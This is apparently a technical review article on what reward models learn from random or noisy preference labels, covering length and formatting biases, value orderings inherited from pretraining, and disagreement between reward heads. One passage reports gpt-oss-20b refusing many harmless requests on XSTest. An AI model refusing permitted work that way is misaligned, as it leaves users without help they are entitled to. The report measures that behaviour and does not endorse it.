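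The number of passes matters much more. Arpit and colleagues trained some of their networks for 1,000 passes, while reward models usually get one. During a single pass, the model predicts each pair's label before training on it, so with random labels the expected average loss can't fall below 0.693. A flat loss curve is therefore no evidence that the weights have stayed the same. Measuring memorisation after one pass requires scoring the training pairs again.

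Some shared patterns appear after just one pass through the training data. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one pass from each of 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 images. With random labels, it misclassified some images more consistently than independent chance would allow, though error rates differed much less between images than with true labels. When the images were random noise, the errors looked like chance. The structure of real inputs evidently made some arbitrary labels easier to fit than others. The same could happen with responses that share a length or format.

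Pretraining is the hardest difference to account for when applying these results to reward models. Apart from BERT and Llama 2, the networks in these experiments started without language pretraining, and most had to build their features while fitting the labels. A reward model already has useful features, and random labels can only alter them. Umar and colleagues found that when only some of the labels were random, large image networks kept their hidden features mostly intact and lost information mainly just before the output. If one pass on random preferences has a similar effect, the base model's features would survive, but the head would learn almost nothing reliable about how to weigh them. The head's random starting weights could then still strongly influence which responses score highest.

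## What happened when reward models were trained on random labels?

When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced every training label with a random one, their reward model chose the better response about as often as chance. It still tended to score longer and more heavily formatted responses slightly higher. This pattern was observed in only one training run, but Wu also found a link between length and score in models trained with half their labels swapped.

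### The training run

Afsharrad and colleagues added a new reward head to an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and trained it for five passes over the 8,677 training pairs in HelpSteer2. In separate runs, they replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels with random draws from the dataset's seven-level scale. They kept the other settings the same, including a low learning rate of one millionth.

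They used an ordinal loss instead of the Bradley-Terry loss, so the model had to predict how strong a preference is as well as its direction. Alongside the scores, the model learns six cut-points that divide the margins into seven ranges, one for each level of the scale. In this version of the loss, the cut-points are symmetric around zero. The further a margin is above zero, the more probability the model gives to a strong preference for the first response.

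The best margin for random labels is still zero. With cut-points at ±0.29, ±0.92 and ±1.79, a zero margin gives each of the seven levels a probability of one in seven, which is how often each level occurs. The margins that arise by chance are also about as large as before. For a linear head trained to convergence on n pairs, each axis contributes about 3.1/n to the variance of the margin, compared with 4/n for coin-toss labels under the Bradley-Terry loss.

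HelpSteer2 is small enough for that chance ordering to matter. A linear head on this model could fit every coin-toss label if there were fewer than 8,192 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has only slightly more. But the training was too short for the model to fit random labels, and Afsharrad and colleagues report that its accuracy on the training pairs barely improved. After five passes with clean labels, the model predicted the exact level on 60.2% of training pairs and 29.7% of test pairs, compared with about 14% for guessing. This difference between random and clean labels is consistent with the image experiments, where models were slow to start fitting random labels.

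### Accuracy fell to about chance

RewardBench groups its preference pairs into four categories, and guessing gives 50% in each. These are the model's accuracies:

| Labels replaced | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 72.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 93.0% | 67.8% | 88.5% | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 89.4% | 63.6% | 87.8% | 61.9% | 75.7% |
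| 75% | 87.2% | 54.8% | 74.3% | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 54.2% | 44.1% | 48.0% | 66.8% | 53.2% |

Replacing the first three quarters of the labels with random ones lowered the average by 12 points, and replacing the last quarter lowered it by another 19. The model evidently learned a good deal from even a small share of informative labels, because random labels, unlike informative ones, cancel out on average.

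Whether the labels still carried information mattered much more than how many were altered. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label one step up or down the scale, which never reverses a preference, the average was 84.6%, slightly higher than with clean labels.

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the model trained on fully random labels learned essentially nothing, which is close to right as far as quality is concerned. But a model that ranks some styles above others by default can also score near 50%, and a benchmark has to vary style and quality separately to detect this.

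### Elaborate answers still scored higher

RM-Bench, the other benchmark in the paper, does this. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, wrote three versions of a correct or appropriate response to each prompt and three versions of a flawed one. One version is concise, one is detailed plain text, and one is detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Comparing every good version with every flawed version gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three groups:

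- **Easy:** the good response has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both responses have the same style.
- **Hard:** the flawed response has the more elaborate style.

One example shows the problem that Hard pairs are meant to expose. A reward model gave a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47, and adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

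Every Easy comparison has a mirror image among the Hard ones. If a good Markdown response meets a flawed concise one in an Easy pair, a good concise response meets a flawed Markdown one in a Hard pair. A model whose scores ignored style would therefore have the same accuracy on both groups, and a model that always favoured the elaborate style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. The difference between the two accuracies also gives the share of mixed-style comparisons in which the more elaborate response scored higher:

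share = (1 + Easy − Hard) / 2.

| Labels replaced | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard | More elaborate response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 44 points | 72% |
| 25% | 85.7% | 67.7% | 43.0% | 43 points | 71% |
| 50% | 88.6% | 65.5% | 34.6% | 54 points | 77% |
| 75% | 76.8% | 61.9% | 40.5% | 36 points | 68% |
| 100% | 54.2% | 44.2% | 37.1% | 17 points | 59% |

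The model trained on fully random labels scored the more elaborate response higher in 59% of comparisons between responses of different styles. It had a weak default tendency to rank responses by style, although its training labels favoured one style over another only by chance.

The tendency was much stronger with clean labels, which produced a gap of 44 points between Easy and Hard. Most of the usual preference for elaborate answers therefore seems to come from learning the labels. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model in Liu and colleagues' tests, had a gap of 42 points.

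*A Long Way to Go* (2023) suggests how informative labels produce such a gap. It tracked the margin on each training pair over several passes and found that the pairs a model ranked correctly with high confidence were mostly ones in which annotators had chosen the longer response. In most of the model's confident mistakes, annotators had chosen the shorter one. Length is easy to learn because it agrees with many real labels. With random labels, any such agreement would arise only by chance.

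### Below chance on Chat and Safety

The average accuracy on RM-Bench was 45.2% after training on random labels, which is lower than guessing. The four subject areas differed:

| Area | Accuracy after random labels | Average length with Markdown, good response | Average length with Markdown, flawed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 42.6% | 423 tokens | 489 tokens |
| Safety | 39.8% | 385 tokens | 438 tokens |
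| Math | 48.5% | 720 tokens | 720 tokens |
| Code | 49.8% | 664 tokens | 658 tokens |

Random scores would be very unlikely to produce the Safety result. Even if the nine comparisons on each prompt counted as one, the standard error over 441 prompts would be 2.4 points, and the result is about 10 points below 50%. An accuracy well below 50% suggests a systematic ordering just as much as one well above 50% does.

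A slight preference for length would explain the pattern across areas. In Chat and Safety, the flawed responses are longer on average even when the style is the same. In Math and Code, the lengths are nearly equal and accuracy is close to half. This preference would also explain why the model scored below half on Normal pairs, where style can't affect the result. Afsharrad and colleagues didn't measure the correlation between length and score, so this explanation is an inference from averages.

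The Safety result has another possible explanation. In 284 of the 441 Safety prompts, the user asks for something harmful and the good response is a refusal. A model that scores refusals low for any reason, such as their stock phrasing, would be wrong on most of these prompts but right on many of the other 157, where the request only sounds dangerous and the refusal is the flawed response. Measuring accuracy separately on the two kinds of prompt, with response length held equal, would help distinguish the explanations.

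### Why Reasoning stayed above chance

The random-label model's 66.8% on RewardBench's Reasoning category is hard to reconcile with having learned nothing, unless the pairs differ in some way that has little to do with reasoning. RM-Bench's Math and Code pairs allow a partial check. They also contain one correct and one incorrect solution, but GPT-4o wrote both, and their average lengths differ by at most about 3% in each style. The random-label model scored at chance on these pairs.

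Liu and colleagues built their benchmark this way because earlier ones often took the better response from a stronger language model and the worse response from a weaker one, so a reward model could do well by favouring the stronger model's style. If the correct and incorrect solutions in RewardBench's Reasoning pairs differ in length, layout or authorship, a reward model whose default ordering happens to favour the correct ones could score well above 50% without being able to check a solution. The contrast with RM-Bench makes this plausible, but scoring the same pairs with simple rules, such as always choosing the shorter response, would test it directly.

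The Reasoning score also varies widely when the labels are clean. Afsharrad and colleagues trained the same base model on HelpSteer2 with six different losses, and its Reasoning accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 80.4%. The random-label model's 66.8% is within that range.

More preference data can lower a model's Reasoning score. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO and used its implicit reward to rank the responses in each RewardBench pair. Training on the full dataset of about 60,000 preferences instead of 5,000 raised accuracy on Chat from 64.3% to 75.7% but lowered accuracy on Reasoning from 80.9% to 75.9%. A high Reasoning score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what annotators prefer in general.

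### How much a single run can show

Afsharrad and colleagues used random seed 0 for all their experiments, so they apparently ran each noise level only once. Some of the differences between noise levels are probably just variation between runs. For the same loss, base model and dataset with clean labels, the paper reports an RM-Bench Easy-Hard gap of 31 points in the main results and 44 in the noise experiments. This may be because the main results come from eight passes over the data and the noise experiments from five. Oddly, the clean RewardBench scores in the two sets of results are identical to three decimal places.

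Two clean-label results differ by 13 points, so the rise to 54 points at 50% replacement and the fall to 36 at 75% are hard to interpret. The 17-point gap at 100% replacement stands out more. It is slightly below the range of 21 to 68 points found across all 36 clean-label runs in the main results, which cover three base models, two datasets and six losses.

A single run also can't show whether the remaining preference for elaborate answers arose by chance. It could have come from the particular random labels or starting weights of the head in that run, or from something that would recur in every run, such as the pretrained model or information that entered the training procedure.

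Checkpoint selection can let information about preferences into a reward model even when every training label is random. Afsharrad and colleagues save several versions of a model during training and keep the one that ranks validation pairs most accurately. The validation labels in their noise experiments were clean, so if they followed this rule there, correct labels helped choose the final model. If the validation annotators tended to prefer longer answers, the rule would tend to select a version that scored longer answers higher. Deciding in advance which checkpoint to keep would remove this problem.

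### Several seeds with half the labels swapped

Wu trained reward models on the same amount of noise with five seeds for DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model with 86 million weights, and three for Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion. Wu trained each model for one pass over HH-RLHF. With half the labels swapped, DeBERTa's accuracy on the 8,552 test pairs fell to chance, its margins were centred on zero, and it made almost no confident predictions.

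Wu also measured the correlation between score and length, and concluded that a model trained on pure noise orders its scores by length. The paper gives two different rank correlations for the model trained with 50% of labels swapped. In the main text it is 0.39, up from an ordinary correlation of 0.16 with clean labels. In the appendix it is 0.16, and the ordinary correlation is 0.15. If score and length were roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.39 would mean that the longer of two randomly chosen responses scored higher about 63% of the time, a substantial default ordering, while 0.16 would mean about 55%, a weak one.

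Either value could overstate how much length affects best-of-n selection. Wu calculated the correlations over all 17,104 test responses together, so they mix differences between responses to the same prompt with differences between prompts, which the training loss does not constrain. Long responses could score higher overall because they tend to answer certain kinds of prompt, even if length did not affect how the model ranked responses to the same prompt. Correlations calculated within each pair would show whether it did.

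Another of Wu's measurements does compare responses to the same prompt. The DeBERTa models trained with half the labels swapped disagreed with the clean-label model on 43.7% of test pairs (±1.5 points across the five seeds), while two unrelated orderings would disagree on about 50%. The noise-trained models therefore shared some of the clean model's ordering, even though their accuracy was at chance.

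Wu's figures, including the small spread across seeds, suggest that most seeds settled on the same sign. If each seed's sign had been random, some models would probably have agreed with the clean model more than half the time and others less, and the average would have been close to 50%. Length is a plausible candidate for the shared feature, since scores rose with length in the clean models too.

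A less interesting explanation is that the clean and noisy models agree because they started with identical reward heads, traces of which could remain after training. This may have happened because Wu used the same list of seeds for both conditions. Comparing noise-trained models with clean models from different seeds would separate this effect from an ordering supplied by the pretrained network. Reporting the length correlation for each seed would also help. If the signs were random, all five seeds would agree in only one of sixteen experiments on average, so even a small study can give useful evidence about the sign.

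### Controls with some information left

Two other studies include conditions that resemble random preference labels but leave the model something to learn from. In the first, Chittepu and colleagues randomised labels about the strength of preferences. Their method starts from ordinary preference pairs and also labels which of two preferences is stronger. Training pushes the stronger preference's margin above the weaker one's. To test whether the strength labels matter, they flipped each one with a probability of one half.

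Randomizing the strength labels removes all information about which of two preferences is stronger, but each preference still identifies the correct chosen response. Each training step uses only the preference labelled as stronger and raises the score of its chosen response relative to its rejected one. If the label is wrong, the step uses the other preference, whose chosen response is also correct, so the model still receives valid preference training throughout.

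When Chittepu and colleagues paired preferences at random, training with random strength labels slightly lowered accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset. When they matched each preference with weaker ones, so that weak preferences appeared more often, accuracy rose slightly. They suggest that this second version's high accuracy, about 80% before they added noise, may come mainly from the choice of comparisons and not from the strength labels. In both versions, the trained models' responses got worse and their margins tracked the strength of preferences less closely, so benchmark accuracy can hold up under random labels even when information has been lost.

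In the second study, *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model's hidden states instead of a reward model. They used 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions, and trained the hidden states for two actions to be more similar when people judged the actions similarly. The training uses a Bradley-Terry loss, but on comparisons of similarity rather than preference, such as whether action A is closer to B than to C. As a control, they shuffled the judgements among actions within each of five moral categories, such as care and harm or loyalty and betrayal.

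When the model was trained on real judgements, the correlation between its similarities and people's rose from about 0.05 to between 0.24 and 0.28. With shuffled judgements, the correlation rose briefly, then returned to its starting level or below. Li and colleagues attribute the brief rise to matches that happened to remain after shuffling. They kept the checkpoint with the highest correlation on correct validation judgements, and they acknowledge that this gave the shuffled control some real structure.

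The selected control models behaved differently from the originals. HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests under attack. Training with real judgements lowered the attack success rate for the language model Qwen3-14B by 9.2 points, and training with shuffled judgements lowered it by 4.4. In a separate run on Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues tracked attack success throughout training and found no detectable change with shuffled judgements. Selection may explain part of the difference between these results, although the models also differed in size.

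Shuffled judgements had the largest effect on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that refused many harmless requests. Its score on XSTest, which measures how well a model refuses unsafe requests while answering safe ones, rose from 54.4 to 87.6 with shuffled judgements and to 89.0 with real ones. DPO on the real judgements raised it to 93.0. Most of this improvement evidently didn't require the judgements to match the actions, so some other part of the training must have changed how the model handled harmless requests.

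## What ordering does the pretrained model supply?

Reward models built on different base models rank the same words differently, and the differences match the probabilities the base models give those words. But all of these reward models learned from informative labels, so this result doesn't show that a base model would supply the same ordering if the labels were random.

### Agency and communion

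A reward model can score any text, even a single word, so researchers can search for the answers it scores highest. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied ten reward models from the upper part of the RewardBench leaderboard, four based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which was about 256,000 tokens for the Gemma models and 128,000 for the Llama models. One developer had trained a Gemma model and a Llama model on the same preference data. The Gemma model scored variants of "love" highest, and the Llama model scored variants of "freedom" highest.

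*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was a general pattern, using word lists that psychologists had compiled. The lists contain agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "ability"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "family" and "friendship"). The same ten reward models scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts, half of which asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

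When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, usually considered medium. The difference also appeared among the top-ranked tokens, which matter most for best-of-n. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

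A second word list, covering five moral concerns, gave a less clear result. When prompted for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity were in the same direction when the models were prompted for the worst thing. If the scores reflected a judgement that authority is good, the difference for authority should have reversed. Some of these orderings may reflect a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the prompt.

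The ten models also differ in size and RewardBench rank, which confounds the comparison of base models. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion. Those three ranked second, third and fifth on RewardBench at the time of the 2025 study, ahead of every Llama model. When Christian and colleagues used both base model and RewardBench rank to predict how similarly two reward models ordered the tokens, rank had a coefficient of 0.69 and base model only 0.05. With so few models, the effects of base model and rank are hard to separate.

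### The same split in the base models

If the difference comes from pretraining, it should also appear in the language models themselves. Christian and colleagues measured the log probabilities that the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns, using the same 54 prompts. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher as answers to the positive prompts, while Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher. The pattern reversed for the negative prompts. The versions without instruction tuning showed the same results, so the difference existed before instruction tuning.

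They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Since the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by e^(score/β) and rescales, we can solve for the score if we know the policy before and after:

score(x, y) = β × log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + c(x).

Here π₁ is the starting model, π₂ is the final one, and c(x) is a constant that depends only on the prompt x. Suppose Gemma gives "freedom" a probability of 0.1 and "love" 0.6, while Llama gives them 0.5 and 0.2. With β = 1, the log ratios are 1.61 for "freedom" and −1.10 for "love", a margin of 2.71 in favour of "freedom". A reward model with that margin would turn Gemma's odds of 1 to 6 for "freedom" over "love" into Llama's odds of 5 to 2.

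Any two language models have a log ratio, as long as each gives some probability to any text the other can write. The formula therefore describes how the models differ. It doesn't show that anyone trained either of them on this reward, or that a reward model built on one of them will assign these scores.

The raw log ratio can also be high for tokens that neither model would ever produce. If a meaningless token has a probability of 10⁻¹² in one model and 10⁻⁹ in the other, its log ratio is 6.9, far above that of "freedom" in the example. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. In the example, "freedom" then scores 0.48 and the meaningless token almost zero. As a check, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority. The weighted score ranked those ten words highest, provided the prompts had the same format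 as in training.

Between the small Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 shared tokens, at 0.504. The Markdown marker for bold text, which Gemma was more likely to open with, scored lowest, at −0.506, followed by "Love" at −0.386. The largest difference between these two models was therefore in formatting, by a tiny margin. Against the larger Gemma models, "Love" scored lowest and the marker scored close to zero. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

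### How long the gap lasts

Public reward models differ in data, settings and size, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and used identical data and settings for both, with the Bradley-Terry loss, two passes over the data and 16 pairs per step. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of changing all the weights directly and so takes less computation. They trained one pair of models on the 77,000 preferences in the Skywork dataset, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 preferences from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

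The researchers saved the Skywork models every 1,000 steps and scored the whole vocabulary each time. The gap between Gemma and Llama was widest at the first checkpoint. It narrowed over the first four as the two models moved toward each other, then stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through training. The Gemma model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama model's rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy".

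More data shrank the gap that remained at the end of training, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate it. The choice of dataset made little difference. Every run made two passes through its data, so runs with more pairs also trained for longer, and the smaller gap could be due to the additional preferences, the additional training, or both.

Two further comparisons suggest that 100,000 is not a general threshold:

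- **Another base model.** Reward models based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion words even more strongly than those based on Gemma. The gap between Qwen and the other two remained after the largest run, and in the Skywork run it seemed to widen.
- **Another training method.** A public pair of Gemma and Llama reward models still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 preferences. Their developers had kept the base model's output layer and added a regulariser that preserves the hidden states' usefulness for generating text. Christian and colleagues suggest that this could have preserved the bias, but they did not train the same models without the regulariser.

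### Inherited before training, or learned from the labels?

The first measurement is at step 1,000, when each reward model had already trained on 16,000 preference pairs, about a fifth of the Skywork dataset. This is too late to show whether each reward model starts with its base model's ordering and the labels gradually weaken it, which is the simplest explanation.

It is also unclear how the ordering would get into the scores. A language model's word probabilities come from its output layer, and a standard reward model replaces that layer with a new reward head. A head with random weights is as likely to score communion words above agency words as below them, whatever the base model.

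The other explanation is that both reward models learn much the same thing from the labels, but it generalises differently because the base models have different features. Suppose the labels favour responses that fit the question. A head on Gemma learns which features go with a fitting answer, and these may be strongest for "love" because Gemma was most likely to give that answer. On Llama, they may be strongest for "freedom". The reward models would then match the log probabilities of their base models, even though no ordering had passed directly from base model to reward model. The gap could also narrow with more labels, as the heads learned more precisely what the annotators preferred.

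Some results fit this second explanation better. The public models came from five developers and presumably started from different random heads, yet the Gemma and Llama groups separated in a consistent direction. If the gap were left over from before training, it should have faded in the Qwen run, but it widened. Neither point is decisive. Training the whole network could give an ordering a consistent sign even with a random head, because pretrained weights already have preferred directions.

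Only the first explanation would make this a default ordering. In the second, the reward models learn it from informative labels, and coin-toss labels would not produce it consistently. Three experiments with the same two base models would help to tell them apart:

| Experiment | If the ordering exists before training | If the labels create it through different features |
|---|---|---|
| Score the words at step 0 with many random heads | The usual gap appears with most heads | Gaps go in both directions and average zero |
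| Train on coin-toss labels with many seeds | The gap keeps its usual direction | Gaps go in both directions and average zero |
| Reverse every label | The gap keeps its usual direction, at least early in training | The gap reverses |

The first experiment needs by far the least compute because it requires no training. If both explanations were partly true, reversing the labels would give a less clear result, because the reversed labels would work against an existing ordering. The other two experiments could still detect that ordering on its own.

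### Is fluent text the default?

Fluency, meaning high probability under the base model, is a more general candidate for the default. A language model already ranks all possible responses by probability, so a reward model trained on uninformative labels might keep that ranking.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, describes a proof that any model trained to predict the next token contains a reward of this kind, which can be read directly from the model. The survey calls this the endogenous reward. The proof treats writing as a series of decisions, one per token, and assumes that the training text came from near-optimal writers.

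*LC-ERD* (2026) sets out a version of the derivation. In one standard theory of reinforcement learning, an optimal agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the value of the action including everything that follows from it. A language model chooses each token with a probability proportional to e^(logit), where the logit is the number its output layer assigns to that token. The logits can therefore serve as Q. If s is the text so far, its value V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over all possible next tokens. The reward for adding token a, which turns s into s′, is

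r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′).

What this reward favours becomes clearer after one more step. The log probability of a token is Q(s, a) − V(s), so its reward equals log p(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′). When we add up the rewards for a whole response, each V cancels with the next one, apart from the first and the last. The first depends only on the prompt, and the last is zero if nothing follows the response. This leaves

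total reward = log p(response | prompt) + V(prompt).

The endogenous reward ranks complete responses to the same prompt in the same order as log probability does. The rewards for individual tokens are less meaningful, because adding a constant to all the logits at one position moves reward from one token to its neighbour without changing the model's probabilities.

Ranking by total log probability usually favours short responses, because each additional token lowers the total. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each total −6.9, while a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.8 each total −22.3. The average per token favours the longer response, at −0.22 against −0.69. The random-label model of Afsharrad and colleagues tended to score elaborate responses above concise ones, the opposite of the usual ranking by total log probability. Ranking by average log probability per token could still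 fit that result, but nobody has reported measuring it.

The derivation also concerns the output layer, which an ordinary reward model no longer has. A reward head reads only the hidden state at the last token. Pretraining shaped that state to predict the next token, but the probability of a response depends on predictions at every earlier position. The last hidden state may retain some information about that probability, but there is no particular reason for a random head to score probable responses higher rather than lower.

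### Judges and familiar text

Language models that act as judges seem to favour text to which they assign high probability. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this with perplexity, which is low when a model gives the tokens of a text high probability on average. They used pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people chose between two models' answers. For each pair, they compared the difference in perplexity with the judge's choice and the person's.

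Most of the judges were more likely to choose a response if it had lower perplexity. This effect was stronger than in human annotators for four of the six models in the main comparison, and for Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a further test. Whether the judge had written the response itself made little difference for most judges. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that judges favour their own responses because those responses are familiar.

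Text with low perplexity can also be of high quality, so a judge may have good reasons for favouring familiar text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) raises this problem for studies of self-preference in general and compares each judge's scores with a separate estimate of quality. The Chatbot Arena experiment uses human choices for a similar purpose, although people also disagree and make mistakes.

Familiarity does not explain all self-preference either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, counted how often judges passed answers that failed a stated requirement. They compared each judge's own answers with those of unrelated models, using only the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity for that judge. On coding problems, judges wrongly passed their own answers at 1.48 times the rate for other models' answers. The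 ratio was 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on an instruction-following test, where the result was compatible with no difference. If perplexity fully explained self-preference, all three ratios should have been close to 1.

The most important difference here between these judges and reward models is that the judges have no new scoring head. Wataoka and colleagues obtained each verdict from the probabilities that the model's original output layer assigned to the letters "A" and "B", so pretraining and later tuning could determine whether lower- or higher-perplexity text scored higher. The results make a default preference for fluent text plausible in systems that score through the original output layer, but they don't show that a trained reward model falls back on likelihood.

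The closest evidence from trained reward models concerns word frequency. In their 2025 token search, Christian and colleagues found that common English words tended to score higher. Because positive words are more common than negative ones, the team repeated the analysis controlling for sentiment. The table shows how many of the ten reward models had a statistically significant positive link between frequency and score.

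| Question | Before controlling for sentiment | After controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| What is the best thing ever? | 10 | 2 |
| What is the greatest thing ever? | 8 | 5 |
| What is the worst thing ever? | 7 | 8 |

These results suggest that the base model's probabilities may be affecting the reward. The effect is uneven, though, appearing in two models for one question and in five for an almost identical one. A word's frequency in English is also only a rough guide to its probability as an answer to a particular question. Another possible explanation is that annotators favoured responses in plain words.

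The highest-scoring tokens show that likelihood can't be the main influence on these reward models. The most probable first tokens from fine-tuned language models included "The" and "A", whereas one Gemma-based reward model gave some of its highest scores to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The reward model had evidently learned something other than fluency from informative labels. To find out what remains without informative labels, one could train several reward models on random labels and correlate their scores with the base model's log probabilities, within each prompt and at equal length.

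### Ten heads on the same base model

If the base model alone determined the default ordering, reward models that share a base should agree closely. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward heads on one copy of Gemma-2B-IT, an instruction-tuned model with about 2 billion parameters. They first trained the whole model with a single head on roughly 50,000 preference pairs, stopping early. Then they added nine new heads, froze the rest of the model and trained all ten heads on half a pass of the same data. The features the heads shared had therefore already been through some preference training.

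The heads gave the same response substantially different scores. On preferred responses from RewardBench, the median variance across the ten scores was above 3.8 in every category, a standard deviation of about 2 points. The margins also varied between heads, so the heads differed by more than a constant.

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to limited data and the randomness of training. Their set-up suggests a narrower cause, the starting weights, which seem to be all that differed among the nine new heads. All ten heads produced their scores in the same forward pass and their losses were added together, so they apparently saw the same pairs in the same order.

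Given the training settings, much of a head's random initial ordering could have survived, even though the labels were informative. The optimiser, a variant of Adam, typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. The learning rate was 0.00001, so over 2,060 steps a weight would typically move by about 0.02 at most. That is about the size of a typical starting weight in a layer with 2,048 inputs.

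Earlier work seems to point the other way. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) gave each reward model a new random final layer and a different random half of the preference data, then trained the entire network. They hoped that disagreement between the models would reveal which predictions were wrong, but it correlated only weakly with error (at most 0.36). They suspect the models were too similar because they all started from one pretrained network. If so, the models shared errors that comparing their scores could not reveal.

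The two experiments measured different things, so both results can hold. Reward models with the same base can make the same mistakes on some responses while their heads disagree on others. With random labels, we therefore can't tell from a single head which part of an ordering comes from the base model and which from the head's starting weights. Scoring the same responses with many independently initialised heads would separate the two, since the effects of the starting weights would average out.

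## When the labels leave the choice open, does the network pick length or meaning?

It depends on the network and on which features compete. In tests where two rules fit the labels equally well, pretrained networks sometimes followed meaning and sometimes surface features, but length was rarely the surface feature they followed. Whether current reward models score longer answers higher or lower also depends on the model and the test.

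### Labels that fit two rules

Suppose we want to know whether a network sorts sentences by length or by grammar. We train it on sentences like the first two in this table and test it on sentences like the last two.

| Use | Sentence | Contains an adjective | More than five words | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The tall actress waved at the children. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Training | The actress waved. | No | No | 0 |
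| Test | The tall actress waved. | Yes | No | 1 by the adjective rule, 0 by the length rule |
| Test | The actress in the park waved at the children. | No | Yes | 0 by the adjective rule, 1 by the length rule |

The labels are fully informative about the training sentences, but they carry no information about whether to use the length rule or the meaning rule, because both fit every label. Even a perfect fit therefore can't show which rule the network learned. Its answers on the test sentences can, because the two rules give opposite answers there.

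Random preference labels determine neither the axis nor the sign. The labels here leave the axis open but set the sign, because long sentences are labelled 1 and short ones 0. If we had put the adjectives in the short sentences instead, a network that followed length would have learned to label short sentences 1. Experiments of this kind can therefore show which axis a network tends to use, but not whether it favours long sentences by default.

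A linear head on a frozen base model shows what might decide the choice. Suppose long and short sentences sit at +a and −a along one direction of the hidden state, and sentences with and without adjectives sit at +b and −b along another. Every training sentence then lies at (a, b) or (−a, −b). Training from zero can only move the weights along that line, so they end up at k(a, b) for some positive k. A long sentence without an adjective lies at (a, −b), and its score is

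k(a² − b²).

If a is 3 and b is 1, the score is 8k and the head follows length rather than grammar on every test sentence, even though the adjective direction separates the training sentences perfectly. Real features are noisier, and training the whole network can change them, but the example shows that a network can represent a feature well without relying on it.

### What more pretraining changed

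In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) looked for this gap in RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They pretrained twelve versions, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

The researchers fine-tuned each network on 20 ambiguous tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. The grammatical features included whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the surface features included length, title case and the presence of "the". They scored each network from −1, when it always followed the surface rule, to +1, when it always followed the grammatical one.

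They first checked that the networks could learn each feature from unambiguous labels. Most could, though those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words had trouble learning two of the grammatical features, and they left the failures out of the main analysis. On the ambiguous tasks, the networks pretrained on up to 1 billion words still mostly followed surface features. Only RoBERTa-base consistently favoured the grammatical features, and even it followed the surface rule much of the time. More pretraining changed which features the networks used, well after they had learned to represent those features.

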